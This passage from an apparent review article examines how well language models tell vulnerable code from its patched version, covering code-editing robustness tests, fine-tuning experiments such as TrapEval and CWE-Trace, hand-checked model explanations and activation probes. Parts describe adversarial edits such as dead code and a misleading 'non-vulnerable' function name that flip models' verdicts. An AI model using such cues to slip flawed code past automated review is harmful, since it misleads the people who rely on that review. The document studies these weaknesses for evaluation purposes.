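Long reasoning did not protect the models from the edits. Across all ten models in the study, the average score on the open question fell from 53% to 27%. The type of error that increased varied by model. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini's false alarms on safe programs rose from about 22 to 41 and Grok's from about 20 to 45. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 raised few or no extra false alarms and mostly missed more flaws.

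Gemini's score also depended heavily on the question. On the edited programs, it scored 22.9% when the question was open and 80.0% when the prompt named the weakness. Evidently it could still follow most of the edited code when told what to look for. With the open question, the inserted code may have led it to identify problems that were not there.

On the second test, which used patches for 114 real CVEs, each of the ten models handled both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs.

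Other recent work reports similar weaknesses. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites six studies as evidence that renaming, reordering or reformatting code lowers performance, and *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) includes such edits in its tests of fine-tuned models. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found six models brittle under semantics-preserving attacks and suggest that higher accuracy may sometimes go with weaker robustness.

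### Reliance on a cue or unfamiliar code

A fall in score can have causes other than reliance on irrelevant features, though Lu and colleagues argue that it directly shows such reliance because the flaw itself did not change. The disguising edits, drawn from 26 kinds, also make a program stranger than anything a programmer would write. A model may do badly on it because the input is unlike its training data, even if the model never used the features that changed. Dead code also gives a model more to trace, so a model that does follow control flow could make more mistakes.

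Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose score rose after the edits, and only when the prompt named the weakness. Lu and colleagues found that it had explicitly noticed the edits, and they suggest that its training had prepared it for such attacks. A simpler explanation is that the code's odd appearance alone made the model more likely to flag it. It found more of the flaws, but its false alarms rose from about 25 to 49, nearly all of the safe programs. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports the same pattern on edited PrimeVul functions, with higher recall and lower precision. In both cases, the edits seem to have raised the share of code flagged as vulnerable.

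More natural edits can reduce performance much less. In their RevisitVD study, Li and colleagues used four rewrites that programmers might make, such as reversing a comparison or turning one kind of loop into another. UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average. In Risse and Böhme's experiment on Devign, the same base model lost 4.3 points, the largest drop among the six models. This comparison suggests that the kind of edit matters a great deal. It does not rule out that UniXcoder relies on names and length, because the training data differed and rewriting a loop leaves those cues largely unchanged.

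Risse and Böhme anticipated the objection and used a simple statistical model of code to measure how surprising each edited function was. Renaming the parameters was the only edit that made functions more surprising than the originals, and it was among the least harmful, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. But their measure looked only at pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a pointless function whose individual lines look normal would hardly register as surprising.

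The best existing control is in SecLLMHolmes, although Ullah and colleagues did not present it as one. One of their edits gives a function a random name, and another gives an unsafe function a name that describes it as "non-vulnerable". Both names are unusual, but only the second suggests an answer. Across the five best models and their prompts, the random name turned a right answer wrong in 8 of 168 cases, and the misleading name did so in 56 of 168. The two edits were applied to partly different programs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. These models did use the meaning of names, though GPT-4 used it much less than PaLM 2 or CodeLlama, with 3 of its 36 answers going wrong.

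The same idea would work for other cues. Researchers could compare edits whose tokens the model rates as equally probable, where only one edit changes the suspected cue. They could also add the cue to some functions and remove it from others. If a model treats `memcpy` as a sign of danger, adding a harmless call should produce more flags and removing one should produce fewer, whatever the true label. If the model were only reacting to unfamiliar code, there would be no reason to expect adding and removing the call to have opposite effects.

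Another control is to ask the model what the edited code does, for example whether a certain line can run with `n` equal to 500. If it answers correctly but still changes its verdict, it has not simply failed to follow the code. It would also help to make the same edit to both versions of a vulnerable-patched pair. If the edit only makes the model flag more code overall, the flag rate will rise but the net score may not change. All of these comparisons require repeated runs on the unedited code to show how often the answers change without an edit. No published study seems to have combined these controls on a current reasoning model.

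## Training experiments: unrelated safe code versus patched code

Edits to test code show how a trained detector reacts, but not what it learned from its training data. Researchers can investigate that by changing the data. In most training sets, the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, so a model can reduce its errors just by learning what kind of function tends to be vulnerable. This doesn't help if the safe examples are patched versions of the same functions.

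### The TrapEval experiment

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, first posted in January 2026 and revised since, compares the two kinds of training using a framework called TrapEval. The researchers merged DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes, then built two datasets that pair the same vulnerable functions with either unrelated safe functions or their patched versions. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both, giving the model one function at a time. They trained some models to give only a verdict and others to write out their reasoning first.

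Llama-3.1-8B, trained with unrelated safe code and without reasoning, had an F1 of 83.72% on test data of the same kind. When the safe functions in the test were patches, it wrongly flagged 94.38% of them as vulnerable.

The first version of the paper gives detailed results for all five models without reasoning, averaged here. The gap is recall minus the false alarm rate. It equals the net score when every pair in the test is complete.

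| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Recall | False alarms | Gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Patches | 22.8% | 21.3% | 1.6 points | 27.3% |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 81.5% | 21.2% | 60.3 points | 82.0% |
| Unrelated | Patches | 93.9% | 90.7% | 3.2 points | 70.7% |
| Patches | Patches | 70.4% | 60.8% | 9.6 points | 64.3% |
| Patches | Unrelated | 74.2% | 75.9% | −1.8 points | 62.8% |

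Models trained on unrelated safe code could separate vulnerable functions from unrelated ones well, but could hardly tell vulnerable functions from their patches. The TrapEval team concludes that the models learned to recognise risky kinds of code, such as memory management, rather than flaws. The experiment doesn't show whether they used the code's purpose or another feature, such as length, which is a strong cue in PrimeVul.

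The false alarm rate on patches seems somewhat inflated. The vulnerable functions in both tests come from the same pool, so a model should catch about the same share in each, but models trained on unrelated safe code caught 81.5% in one test and 93.9% in the other. The revised version shows a similar gap, with one model at 84.97% and 96.98%. Some vulnerable functions in the paired test may have been in the training data for the unrelated condition, and a model that had memorised them would tend to flag their near-identical patches too. This leakage can't explain the whole result, because a model that ignored the patch would still flag patched versions about as often as it flags unfamiliar vulnerable functions, which is more than 80% of the time.

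### An F1 of 72% for flagging everything

In the revised version, models trained on unrelated safe code have an F1 of about 72% on pairs, down from 84%. A program that flagged every function would do about as well on the pairs.

To check this, we need *v*, the share of test functions that are vulnerable. Accuracy is the share of vulnerable functions times recall, plus the share of safe functions times the rate at which the model clears them. In the first version, Qwen3-8B was 57.1% accurate on the paired test. It flagged 95.6% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 8.6% of the patched ones, so

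$$0.571=0.956\,v+0.086\,(1-v),\qquad v\approx 0.558$$

By the formula for the fixed-rate detector, a program that flags everything then has an F1 of

$$F1=\frac{2v}{1+v}=\frac{1.116}{1.558}\approx 0.716$$

Qwen3-8B's F1 was 0.713, and the other four models scored between 0.695 and 0.714. All five did slightly worse than a program that flags all code as vulnerable without reading it. Such a program would score about 0.72 to 0.73 in the revised version.

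F1 also ranks the two kinds of training in the wrong order. On pairs, models trained on patches averaged a lower F1 than models trained on unrelated safe code (64.3% against 70.7%), even though the patch-trained models' gap was three times as wide. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two groups either. It averaged about 56.5% for both, and flagging every function as vulnerable would score 55.8%.

### What training on patches adds

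Training on patches widened the gap on pairs from 3.2 to 9.6 points. On a balanced test, a 9.6-point gap means just under 55% accuracy, so the gain is modest.

The original data split may have hidden part of the gap. It could put a vulnerable function in the training set and its patch in the test set, or the reverse, so the model would have learned the opposite label for a near-copy of the test function. For a later analysis, the TrapEval team kept both versions in the same split and retrained the models. The gap then ranged from about 7 points for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 16 for Qwen3-8B, calculated from results that leave out the pairs with the largest changes. The upper end is close to the gap of about 20 points (59.8% accuracy) that Risse and Böhme's much smaller models reached after training on pairs.

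The TrapEval paper says that training on patches forces a model to find the small differences in logic that make code vulnerable, but the last row of the table casts doubt on that. A model that had learned to recognise flaws should do better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. The models trained on patches could not do this at all. They may have learned to recognise signs of a repair, such as an added check, which unrelated safe functions have no particular reason to contain. Or they may have learned something about flaws, but other differences between the two groups of functions masked it.

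### Similar versions and harmless edits

The TrapEval team also tested whether models do worse when the vulnerable and patched versions are more alike. They measured similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares two pieces of code by their words, syntax and data flow. For models trained without reasoning, performance fell slightly as similarity rose. All five correlations were statistically significant, with absolute values between 0.033 and 0.074.

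The first version of the paper concluded from this trend that detection performance depends mainly on similarity. The revised version calls the dependence weak, which is more accurate. Even so, the correlation understates the practical difference. Qwen3-8B was 54.5% accurate on the most similar pairs and 65.3% accurate on the least similar ones. That difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 because each answer is either right or wrong and over 40% of the functions are in the most similar group.

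This is weak evidence that the model relies on surface cues. The model is given one version at a time, so it can't measure how much the patch changed. A larger change leaves more traces in each version, which would help both a detector that understood the code and one that matched familiar phrases.

Semantics-preserving edits lowered F1 by 3.86 to 7.21 points. There were seven kinds, similar to those that Risse and Böhme used. The first version's results for out-of-bounds writes show what happened to Llama-3.1-8B after training on unrelated safe code:

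| Test | Version of the test code | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated safe code | Original | 87% | 21% |
| Unrelated safe code | Edited | 71% | 20% |
| Patches | Original | 98% | 89% |
| Patches | Edited | 78% | 70% |

The edits made Llama somewhat worse at telling vulnerable code from unrelated safe code, since it missed more flaws and raised almost as many false alarms as before. On pairs, it flagged both the vulnerable and patched versions about 20 points less often, so F1 fell while the gap between the two rates barely changed. Similar edits made Claude Sonnet 4 flag more code rather than less. As in the earlier editing experiments, the cause could be reliance on cues or unfamiliar code.

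### Written reasoning

Training with written reasoning made the models flag less code. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on unrelated safe functions, the share of patches wrongly flagged fell from 94.38% to 64.60%. Recall also fell, so the drop in false alarms overstates any improvement.

Models that learned from patches with written reasoning were still close to chance on complete pairs. In the most similar pairs, Qwen3-8B flagged 44% of vulnerable versions and 38% of patched ones. Four of the five models had accuracy between 51% and 56% at every level of similarity. This is no better than the models without reasoning in the paper's first version, although the two versions may not be exactly comparable. Performance no longer correlated significantly with similarity, but performance that is near chance at every level has little room to vary. The written explanations still contained many errors, including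 misread control flow.

The team's reasoning data may have been less useful because a stronger model wrote each explanation after receiving information about the vulnerability. It could therefore justify the known answer without working it out from the code. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared this method with one in which a stronger model tries each problem unaided and only the sound explanations are kept. The second method worked better, because explanations written with knowledge of the answer sometimes described problems that were not in the code. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own answers, worked better than training it to imitate either kind of explanation.

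### CWE-Trace: pairs from the Linux kernel

TrapEval varied the safe examples in training, while *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) kept a single test and varied the models and training datasets. Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, has 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, 314 from CVEs dated before 2025 and 103 from 2025. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security.

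Zibaeirad and Vieira added surrounding definitions to the samples where needed and kept functions together if a flaw involved several of them. In one case, the kernel used a true-or-false field to track something that several parts of the program could use at once. The function that sets the field looks correct until the reader sees the field's definition in another file. The fix turned the field into a counter.

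They asked each model about each version separately, once with an open question and once with the suspected weakness named. A refusal to decide counted as an error. Among eight untuned models and 15 fine-tuned variants, CodeLlama without fine-tuning had the best overall accuracy, at 52.1%. That figure is an average that gives the set of 103 newer pairs the same weight as the set of 314 older ones. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers it to 51.1%.

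The table shows results for the open question on the older pairs. The Llama variants differ only in the dataset used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 96.1% | 4.5% | 50.3% |
| CodeLlama | 75.9% | 21.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% |
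| Llama, tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama, tuned on MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama, tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama, tuned on LineVul's data | 0.3% | 89.8% | 45.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged nearly everything while GPT-4.1-mini cleared nearly everything, on both the older and newer pairs and with both questions. Other models were less consistent. Mistral flagged 88.2% of the older vulnerable versions when the question was open, but only 20.1% when the prompt named the weakness. It also cleared far more patches with the second prompt, so its accuracy stayed just below 50%. A strong tendency to flag or clear code can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

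### What fine-tuning changed on those pairs

Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three base models on five datasets each. They conclude that the base model's tendency has more influence than fine-tuning, which mainly shifts the threshold for labeling code vulnerable. The Llama results support the claim about the threshold. Depending on the dataset, Llama flagged from almost none to 90% of the vulnerable versions, but no variant did better than chance.

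The same results contradict the claim that the base model's tendency dominates, because training on VDISC reversed Llama's preference for labelling code safe. The DeepSeek-R1 results also contradict it. The paper says fine-tuning often strengthened this model's tendency to label code vulnerable, but all five tuned variants leaned towards labelling it safe. Fine-tuning may not have caused that reversal, though, because the untuned DeepSeek-R1 had 7 billion parameters and the tuned one had 32 billion.

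The share of vulnerable examples in training doesn't reliably predict the direction of the shift. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated vulnerable examples to balance most of the datasets. This made about 62% of the Devign examples vulnerable, but after training on them, Qwen3-4B flagged only 1% of the older vulnerable versions.

Qwen3-4B seemed to gain the most from fine-tuning. Its overall accuracy rose from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%, but mainly because the untuned model had given no verdict in about two thirds of cases. Training on Devign had the opposite effect on Llama, which then gave a verdict on only 4% of the older samples.

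About 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets, but the models did not improve more on those than on the rest. This is probably because a dataset can include a CVE without training the model on the vulnerable function. It may contain only other functions that the same commit changed, or keep the vulnerable function out of its training portion. Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that such faults left 84% of the overlapping samples with no useful information to memorise, but their own counts do not support that figure. They list 88 samples with the wrong weakness label and 49 with the vulnerable function held out, so at most 137 of 281, or 49%, have either fault.

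Added context also seemed to have little effect. On the older pairs, untuned models averaged 44.0% on samples with one function and 46.2% on samples with several functions or files. But the two groups contain different vulnerabilities, and the ones that span several functions may be harder. To measure the effect of context, researchers would have to test the same vulnerabilities with and without it.

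In a separate task, the models had to name the exact CWE of a vulnerable sample. Accuracy on the first guess was low, but the reported figures differ. The abstract gives it as below 1.3%, while the body of the paper reports 14.71% for GPT-4.1-mini on the newer samples. The two figures may refer to different parts of the data, since the older samples cover 74 weakness types and the newer ones only 19.

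### New cues or a new threshold

Fine-tuning can change a detector in two ways that produce similar results on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. It can shift the threshold, which changes how many functions the detector flags but not how it ranks them by risk. It can also teach the detector a cue, which changes the ranking by raising the scores of functions that contain the cue, but the scores of the two versions in a pair usually move together.

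TrapEval's unrelated test can separate these explanations. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-LLM-7B flagged 54% of vulnerable functions and 61% of unrelated safe ones. Afterwards, it flagged 81% and 22%. Raising the threshold alone could have cut false alarms to 22%, but it would also have lowered recall below 54%. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how the model ranked the functions, so the model did learn something about the code. What it learned was almost useless on patches, so it probably learned cues that vulnerable functions share with their patched versions.

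CWE-Trace can't settle the question because it has no unrelated safe functions. Its models may have learned many cues from their training data, but tests on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions would show this only as a change in how many functions they flagged. The results show that fine-tuning did not teach the models to recognise the patches, but they don't establish that it only moved the threshold for flagging a function.

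A more direct test would record each model's probability of answering "vulnerable" before and after fine-tuning. If only the threshold had moved, the ranking of the functions would stay the same. If the model had learned to recognise flaws, the vulnerable version would rank above its patch more often, even when the model still called both "vulnerable". In their work on PatchCon, Lu and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the average difference in confidence between the two versions.

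### Small models and low-rank tuning

Both experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's original weights fixed. For a table of weights *W*, training learns two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

$$W+BA$$

The rank *r*, which is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, limits how complex the change can be. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting in TrapEval's first version, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. CWE-Trace used rank 16.

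It is unclear how much this limited the models. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, report that LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning and that its updates tend to use much less capacity than the rank allows. But Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* cites research from Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning when configured correctly. Both sources concern fine-tuning in general. Neither TrapEval nor CWE-Trace includes a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, and Zibaeirad and Vieira did not test other ranks.

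Model size also limits what these experiments show. The TrapEval team doubts that larger models would avoid the problem without a change in architecture or training, but it tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. The largest model that Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned had 32 billion, and they had no untuned version of the same size to compare it with. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, Qwen3.6-27B and Grok 4.3 had net scores above 0.20 without task-specific training, higher than any of TrapEval's fine-tuned models. Neither fine-tuning experiment shows what fine-tuning would do to models that start from that level.

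## What explanations and internal activations show

To judge the early check correctly, a detector has to identify the comparison, determine that it runs before the copy, and connect it to the number of bytes copied. A wrong verdict doesn't show which step failed. To find out, researchers have measured which parts of the code influence a detector's answer, checked the explanations that models write, and looked for traces of the patch in models' internal activations.

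### Which statements influence small detectors

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether four small fine-tuned models (CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5) base their answers on the code where a flaw could occur.

They marked two kinds of code in each function. Potentially vulnerable statements are operations that can go wrong, such as an array index, a pointer access, an addition, or a call to `malloc` or `strcpy`. Safe functions contain them too. A buggy path is the sequence of statements that leads to a flaw according to Infer, a static analyser. Only the D2A dataset includes such paths. Its labels also come from Infer, so learning the paths should have helped a model trained on D2A predict the labels.

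The team then ranked the tokens in each function by their influence on the model. One method combined four attribution tools, which estimate how much each token contributes to the answer. The other two used attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on one token while processing another. If *B* is the set of marked tokens and *M* is an equally large set of the most influential tokens, the alignment is

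$$\text{alignment}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M\cup B|}$$

Alignment with potentially vulnerable statements was almost always below 50%. The medians were between 10% and 20% for the attribution tools and for attention weights, and at most about 10% for the method that tracks how attention moves through the code. The medians for alignment with buggy paths were below 7%.

The formula makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If a share *x* of the marked tokens is among the most influential, the alignment is *x*/(2 − *x*), so an alignment of 20% means that the model's top tokens include a third of the marked ones. More seriously, the study does not report the alignment expected by chance. If a third of a function's tokens were marked, a random choice of tokens would also score about 20%. The models clearly did not concentrate on these statements, but we can't tell whether they favoured them slightly.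 The list of statements is also rough. It leaves out `memcpy`, so it would miss the copy in `store_name`.

The team copied the potentially vulnerable statements to the start of each function and retrained the models. F1 rose in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was UniXcoder's, from 57.2% to 66.8% on D2A, but flagging every function in that dataset would score about 70%, so the model may simply have flagged more code. CodeBERT's alignment with these statements rose on all four datasets, but its F1 fell on two of them, so drawing a model's attention to the right statements is evidently not enough.

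These models are small and dated, and in this study their input was at most 512 tokens. The methods require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply them to closed commercial models.

### Explanations checked by hand

Larger models can explain their verdicts. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models available in March 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on the hand-checked SVEN dataset. On average, the models gave the vulnerable code and its patched version the same answer in 69.7% of pairs, got both right in 16.3% and got both wrong in 14.0%.

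Three of the researchers then read 300 explanations of "vulnerable" verdicts on SVEN's 100 shortest functions and found no errors in 44% of the explanations. The table shows, for each kind of code, how often the explanations that discussed it contained an error about it. A null check tests whether a pointer refers to anything before the program uses the pointer.

| What the explanation discussed | Wrong |
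|---|---|
| Bounds or null check | 80 of 159 (50%) |
| String operation | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Arithmetic | 8 of 96 (8%) |
| Pointer operation | 9 of 147 (6%) |
| Allocating or releasing memory | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| Array index | 1 of 60 (2%) |

In one typical case, the model StarChat flagged a missing null check on a pointer, although the check was three lines earlier. Other errors were less common. Across all 300 explanations, 15 discussed code that wasn't there, 14 drew a conclusion that didn't follow, 14 contradicted themselves and 11 misread the order of execution.

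The 50% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. It includes false alarms on repaired functions, and a model can hardly raise one without overlooking or misjudging what makes the code safe. The sample leaves out all explanations in which a model correctly recognized a check and judged the function safe, as well as those in which it judged a vulnerable function safe because it mistook a broken check for a working one. The study therefore shows that misread checks are common when models flag code, but not how often models misread checks in general.

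At least one of the errors is doubtful. A function called `AllocateDataSet` reserves memory for a table, after a check that limits the table's size. GPT-4 warned that the number of bytes could still be too large for a 32-bit integer. The researchers counted this as a misunderstanding of arithmetic because, by their calculation, the largest possible value fits. With 8-byte pointers it does not:

$$32{,}767\times 32{,}767\times 8=8{,}589{,}410{,}312$$

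This is about twice the largest 32-bit number. It may cause a problem, depending on whether `AllocChunk`, the function that receives the value, accepts a 64-bit size. The code shown to GPT-4 doesn't include that function's definition, so the model may have been right.

Steenhoek and colleagues also tested whether reducing the most common error would improve the models' verdicts. They used static analysis to list where a pointer could be null, where the program checked it and where the program used it, and added this list to the prompt. Code Llama, MagiCoder and Mistral then made 15% to 70% fewer errors about checks, but their verdicts hardly improved. They still missed 23% to 67% of the checks.

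The researchers suspect that the models also fail at a later step, such as working out how variables relate to each other. A model may also reach its verdict for other reasons and then write an explanation to justify it, in which case correcting the explanation would change little.

### The same errors in the C example

The variants of `store_name` show how different misreadings affect the verdict.

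| Variant | Misreading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early check | Overlooks the check | vulnerable (wrong) |
| Late check | Trusts the check, although it runs after the copy | safe (wrong) |
| Wrong-variable check | Assumes that the check limits `n` | safe (wrong) |
| Checked caller | Ignores the limit that the caller sets | vulnerable (wrong) |
| Unchecked copy | Blames `id` instead of `n` | vulnerable (right) |

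The model misses a flaw when it treats a late check or a check on the wrong variable as effective. If it overlooks a working check, it raises a false alarm instead. Counting false alarms would therefore reveal the error in the first row but not the errors in the second and third.

In the last row, the model gives the right label for the wrong reason. The early check does not change `id`, so a model that attributes the vulnerability to `id` in the unchecked version has the same reason to flag the patched one. A single-function test would count the label on the unchecked version as correct, while a paired test would record the pair as both-flagged.

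### Right labels with wrong reasons

Lu and colleagues measured how often this happens in their test of ten models on 114 real CVEs. The models also received callers, type definitions and global variables. GPT-5 again judged the explanations, and security experts had checked the reference explanations.

GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind 2,394 correct verdicts and found it wrong in 725 (30.3%). The share was 34.6% when the question was open and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. Human readers reviewed 400 of GPT-5's judgements and rejected 9% of the "wrong reasoning" ones and 1.5% of the "right reasoning" ones. Correcting for these errors would lower the overall share only slightly, from 30.3% to about 29%.

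In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which a call to `strncpy` reads past the end of a block of memory, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described using `strncpy` as good practice. A programmer who relied on this report would probably change the wrong line. Ullah and colleagues had also found correct answers supported by wrong reasons in SecLLMHolmes.

Results on vulnerable code are much worse than the overall figure, which also counts correct "safe" verdicts that don't require the model to identify a flaw. With the open question, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven out of eight of its detections had the wrong explanation. Three stronger models, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for the label alone, but only about 29% to 50%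 when they also had to give the right cause.

Naming the weakness helped with some flaws more than others. For null pointers, the share of wrong explanations among all answers fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For out-of-bounds writes, the kind of flaw in `store_name`, it fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%.

Lu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that a model which correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. Their evidence is that every model handled both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs, but in many of the other pairs the model never identified the flaw. If a model explained the flaw in 40% of all pairs and also handled the patch correctly in 28% of all pairs, it would understand the patch in 70% of the cases where it understood the flaw.

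### Language models as classifiers of errors

Reading explanations by hand is slow, so two teams had a language model sort them. The TrapEval paper, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, examines wrong verdicts from models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning. Qwen3.5-plus compared each explanation with a reference, proposed eight categories of error from a sample of 3,000 failures, and assigned every failure to one category.

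Two of these categories were much more common in false alarms than in missed flaws. One is misread control flow, such as failing to see that a function returns before it reaches a dangerous line, as it does with the early check. The other is invented library behaviour, such as assuming a safe standard function is unsafe. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated safe code and tested on patches, misread control flow accounted for 32.0% of its false alarms but 6.1% of its missed flaws, and invented library behaviour accounted for 17.7% and 5.2%.

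Missed flaws more often fell under misapplied vulnerability categories or under concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with each other. In one test of DeepSeek-Coder, trained on unrelated safe code, the shares were 37.0% and 24.6%. Misapplied categories were also the most common error overall. Their role in missed flaws is unclear, since a model that calls a function safe doesn't need to categorize the flaw. The model may have detected the problem but classified it as an ordinary bug.

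The TrapEval team warns that these figures describe what one language model wrote about the failures, and do not directly measure how the fine-tuned models reason. The paper reports no human check of the classification. The judge, Qwen3.5-plus, also had to find an error whenever a verdict disagreed with the dataset's label, so a sound explanation would have counted as a mistake if the label was wrong or the patched function had a second flaw. The error patterns were similar across the five models, which the team takes as a sign of a general limitation, but using the same judge for every explanation could also have made the patterns look alike.

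Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort 2,846 wrong explanations into 12 categories that people had defined. People also compared GPT-5's choices with their own, and the agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.72 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Misread code and faulty arguments were the most common problems. One frequent error was ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check. GPT-5 found this error 109 times in DeepSeek-V3's explanations.

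Invented facts were less common, which seems to conflict with the TrapEval results, but much of the difference may come from how the categories are defined. Lu and colleagues count a mistake about a library function as a wrong assumption, and reserve "hallucination" for claims that contradict the code itself, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist. Other categories also overlap, since a judge could describe an overlooked early check as misread control flow or as ignored evidence. Still, both studies and the hand-checked explanations suggest that models often flag safe code because they overlook or misread what makes it safe.

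### Reading the patch from activations

As a model processes a function, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers without changing the model. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on functions from their 1,000 pooled pairs. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a function to get a single list of numbers, *x*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

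$$\text{score}(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

They always tested a probe on projects that it had not seen in training. A pair counted as correct if the vulnerable version scored higher than its patch, which is true when

$$w\cdot(x_{\text{vulnerable}}-x_{\text{patched}})>0$$

The constant *b* cancels, so the probe doesn't need a threshold. Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels too. This makes the task easier than judging one function alone and closer to a side-by-side test.

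To compare the probes with the models' own answers, Cichoń and Dmitruk put the written verdicts on the same scale. A pair-correct result counts as one, a reversed pair as zero, and the same answer for both versions as one half. They also asked each model for an immediate yes or no and compared the probabilities of "yes", which can differ between the two versions even if the model would answer "yes" to both. These are the results for six models on all 1,000 pairs:

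| Model | Written verdict | Immediate answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.6% | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 49.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 47.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.1% | 44.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 80.8% |

The probes did far better than the models' answers, but patches usually add code, so a probe could succeed by measuring length. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, against 64% for their word-frequency classifier. The activations evidently contain information beyond length and vocabulary. The 78% is not strictly comparable with the 50% to 57% for written verdicts, because those figures come from six models and all 1,000 pairs, but even the worst of the 67 probes ranked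 72% of the length-matched pairs correctly.

As the Qwen models get larger, their written verdicts improve, but their immediate answers get worse. In their immediate answers, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B ranked the patched version as more dangerous in about 55% of pairs, more often than chance would explain. They may have treated the code added by the patch as a sign of danger. The Qwen models reason before they write a verdict, which may have helped them correct their immediate answers.

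### Whether the model uses the signal

The probes did much worse on the 125 pairs whose patch removed code, with a median of 55%, which is within the range of chance for so few pairs. They seem to have learned to recognise code that a patch adds. Such a probe could rank the unchecked copy as more vulnerable than the copy with the early check because it associates a size comparison with repaired code. It might also classify the late check as a repair, but nobody has tested probes on pairs like that.

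A probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from labelled examples which differences in the activations go with a patch. Those differences may play no part in the model's verdict. For example, a probe might learn to detect whether a function's name begins with "s", but that wouldn't show that the model uses the first letter to find vulnerabilities. The six probes in the table are almost equally accurate, while the models' written verdicts vary more in accuracy, so the signal the probes detect doesn't seem to explain why some models are better detectors than others.

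Success also depends on how researchers read the activations. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations. It ranked only 43% to 52% of pairs correctly. When they asked it whether the code ended with a bounds or null check, its probability of answering "yes" was at most about five percentage points higher for the patched version.

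The researchers trained the probes on all pairs, and the patched version is longer in most of them. They did not control for length by training probes on length-matched pairs alone. They also did not train probes on a network with random weights. If probes on such a network did nearly as well, the signal would come mostly from the text of the functions and not from anything the model had learned about code.

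To find out whether a model uses the signal, researchers would have to change it. They could shift the activations for a vulnerable function in the direction the probe associates with patched code, then check whether the model calls the function safe. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do this, but they cite research on truthfulness in which similar changes altered models' answers.

They conclude that the low pair scores don't come from a lack of usable information in the functions. That holds for recognising which version is the repaired one, at least when the patch adds code. But the functions may still lack the information needed to establish whether either version is vulnerable. Suppose the developer of the checked caller adds the early check to `store_name` as a precaution, and a dataset labels the two versions "vulnerable" and "safe". A probe could identify the later version from the added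 line, although nobody could have exploited the earlier one. The 78% therefore doesn't show how many of the pairs can be decided from the functions alone.

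## Whether the pair benchmarks are a fair test

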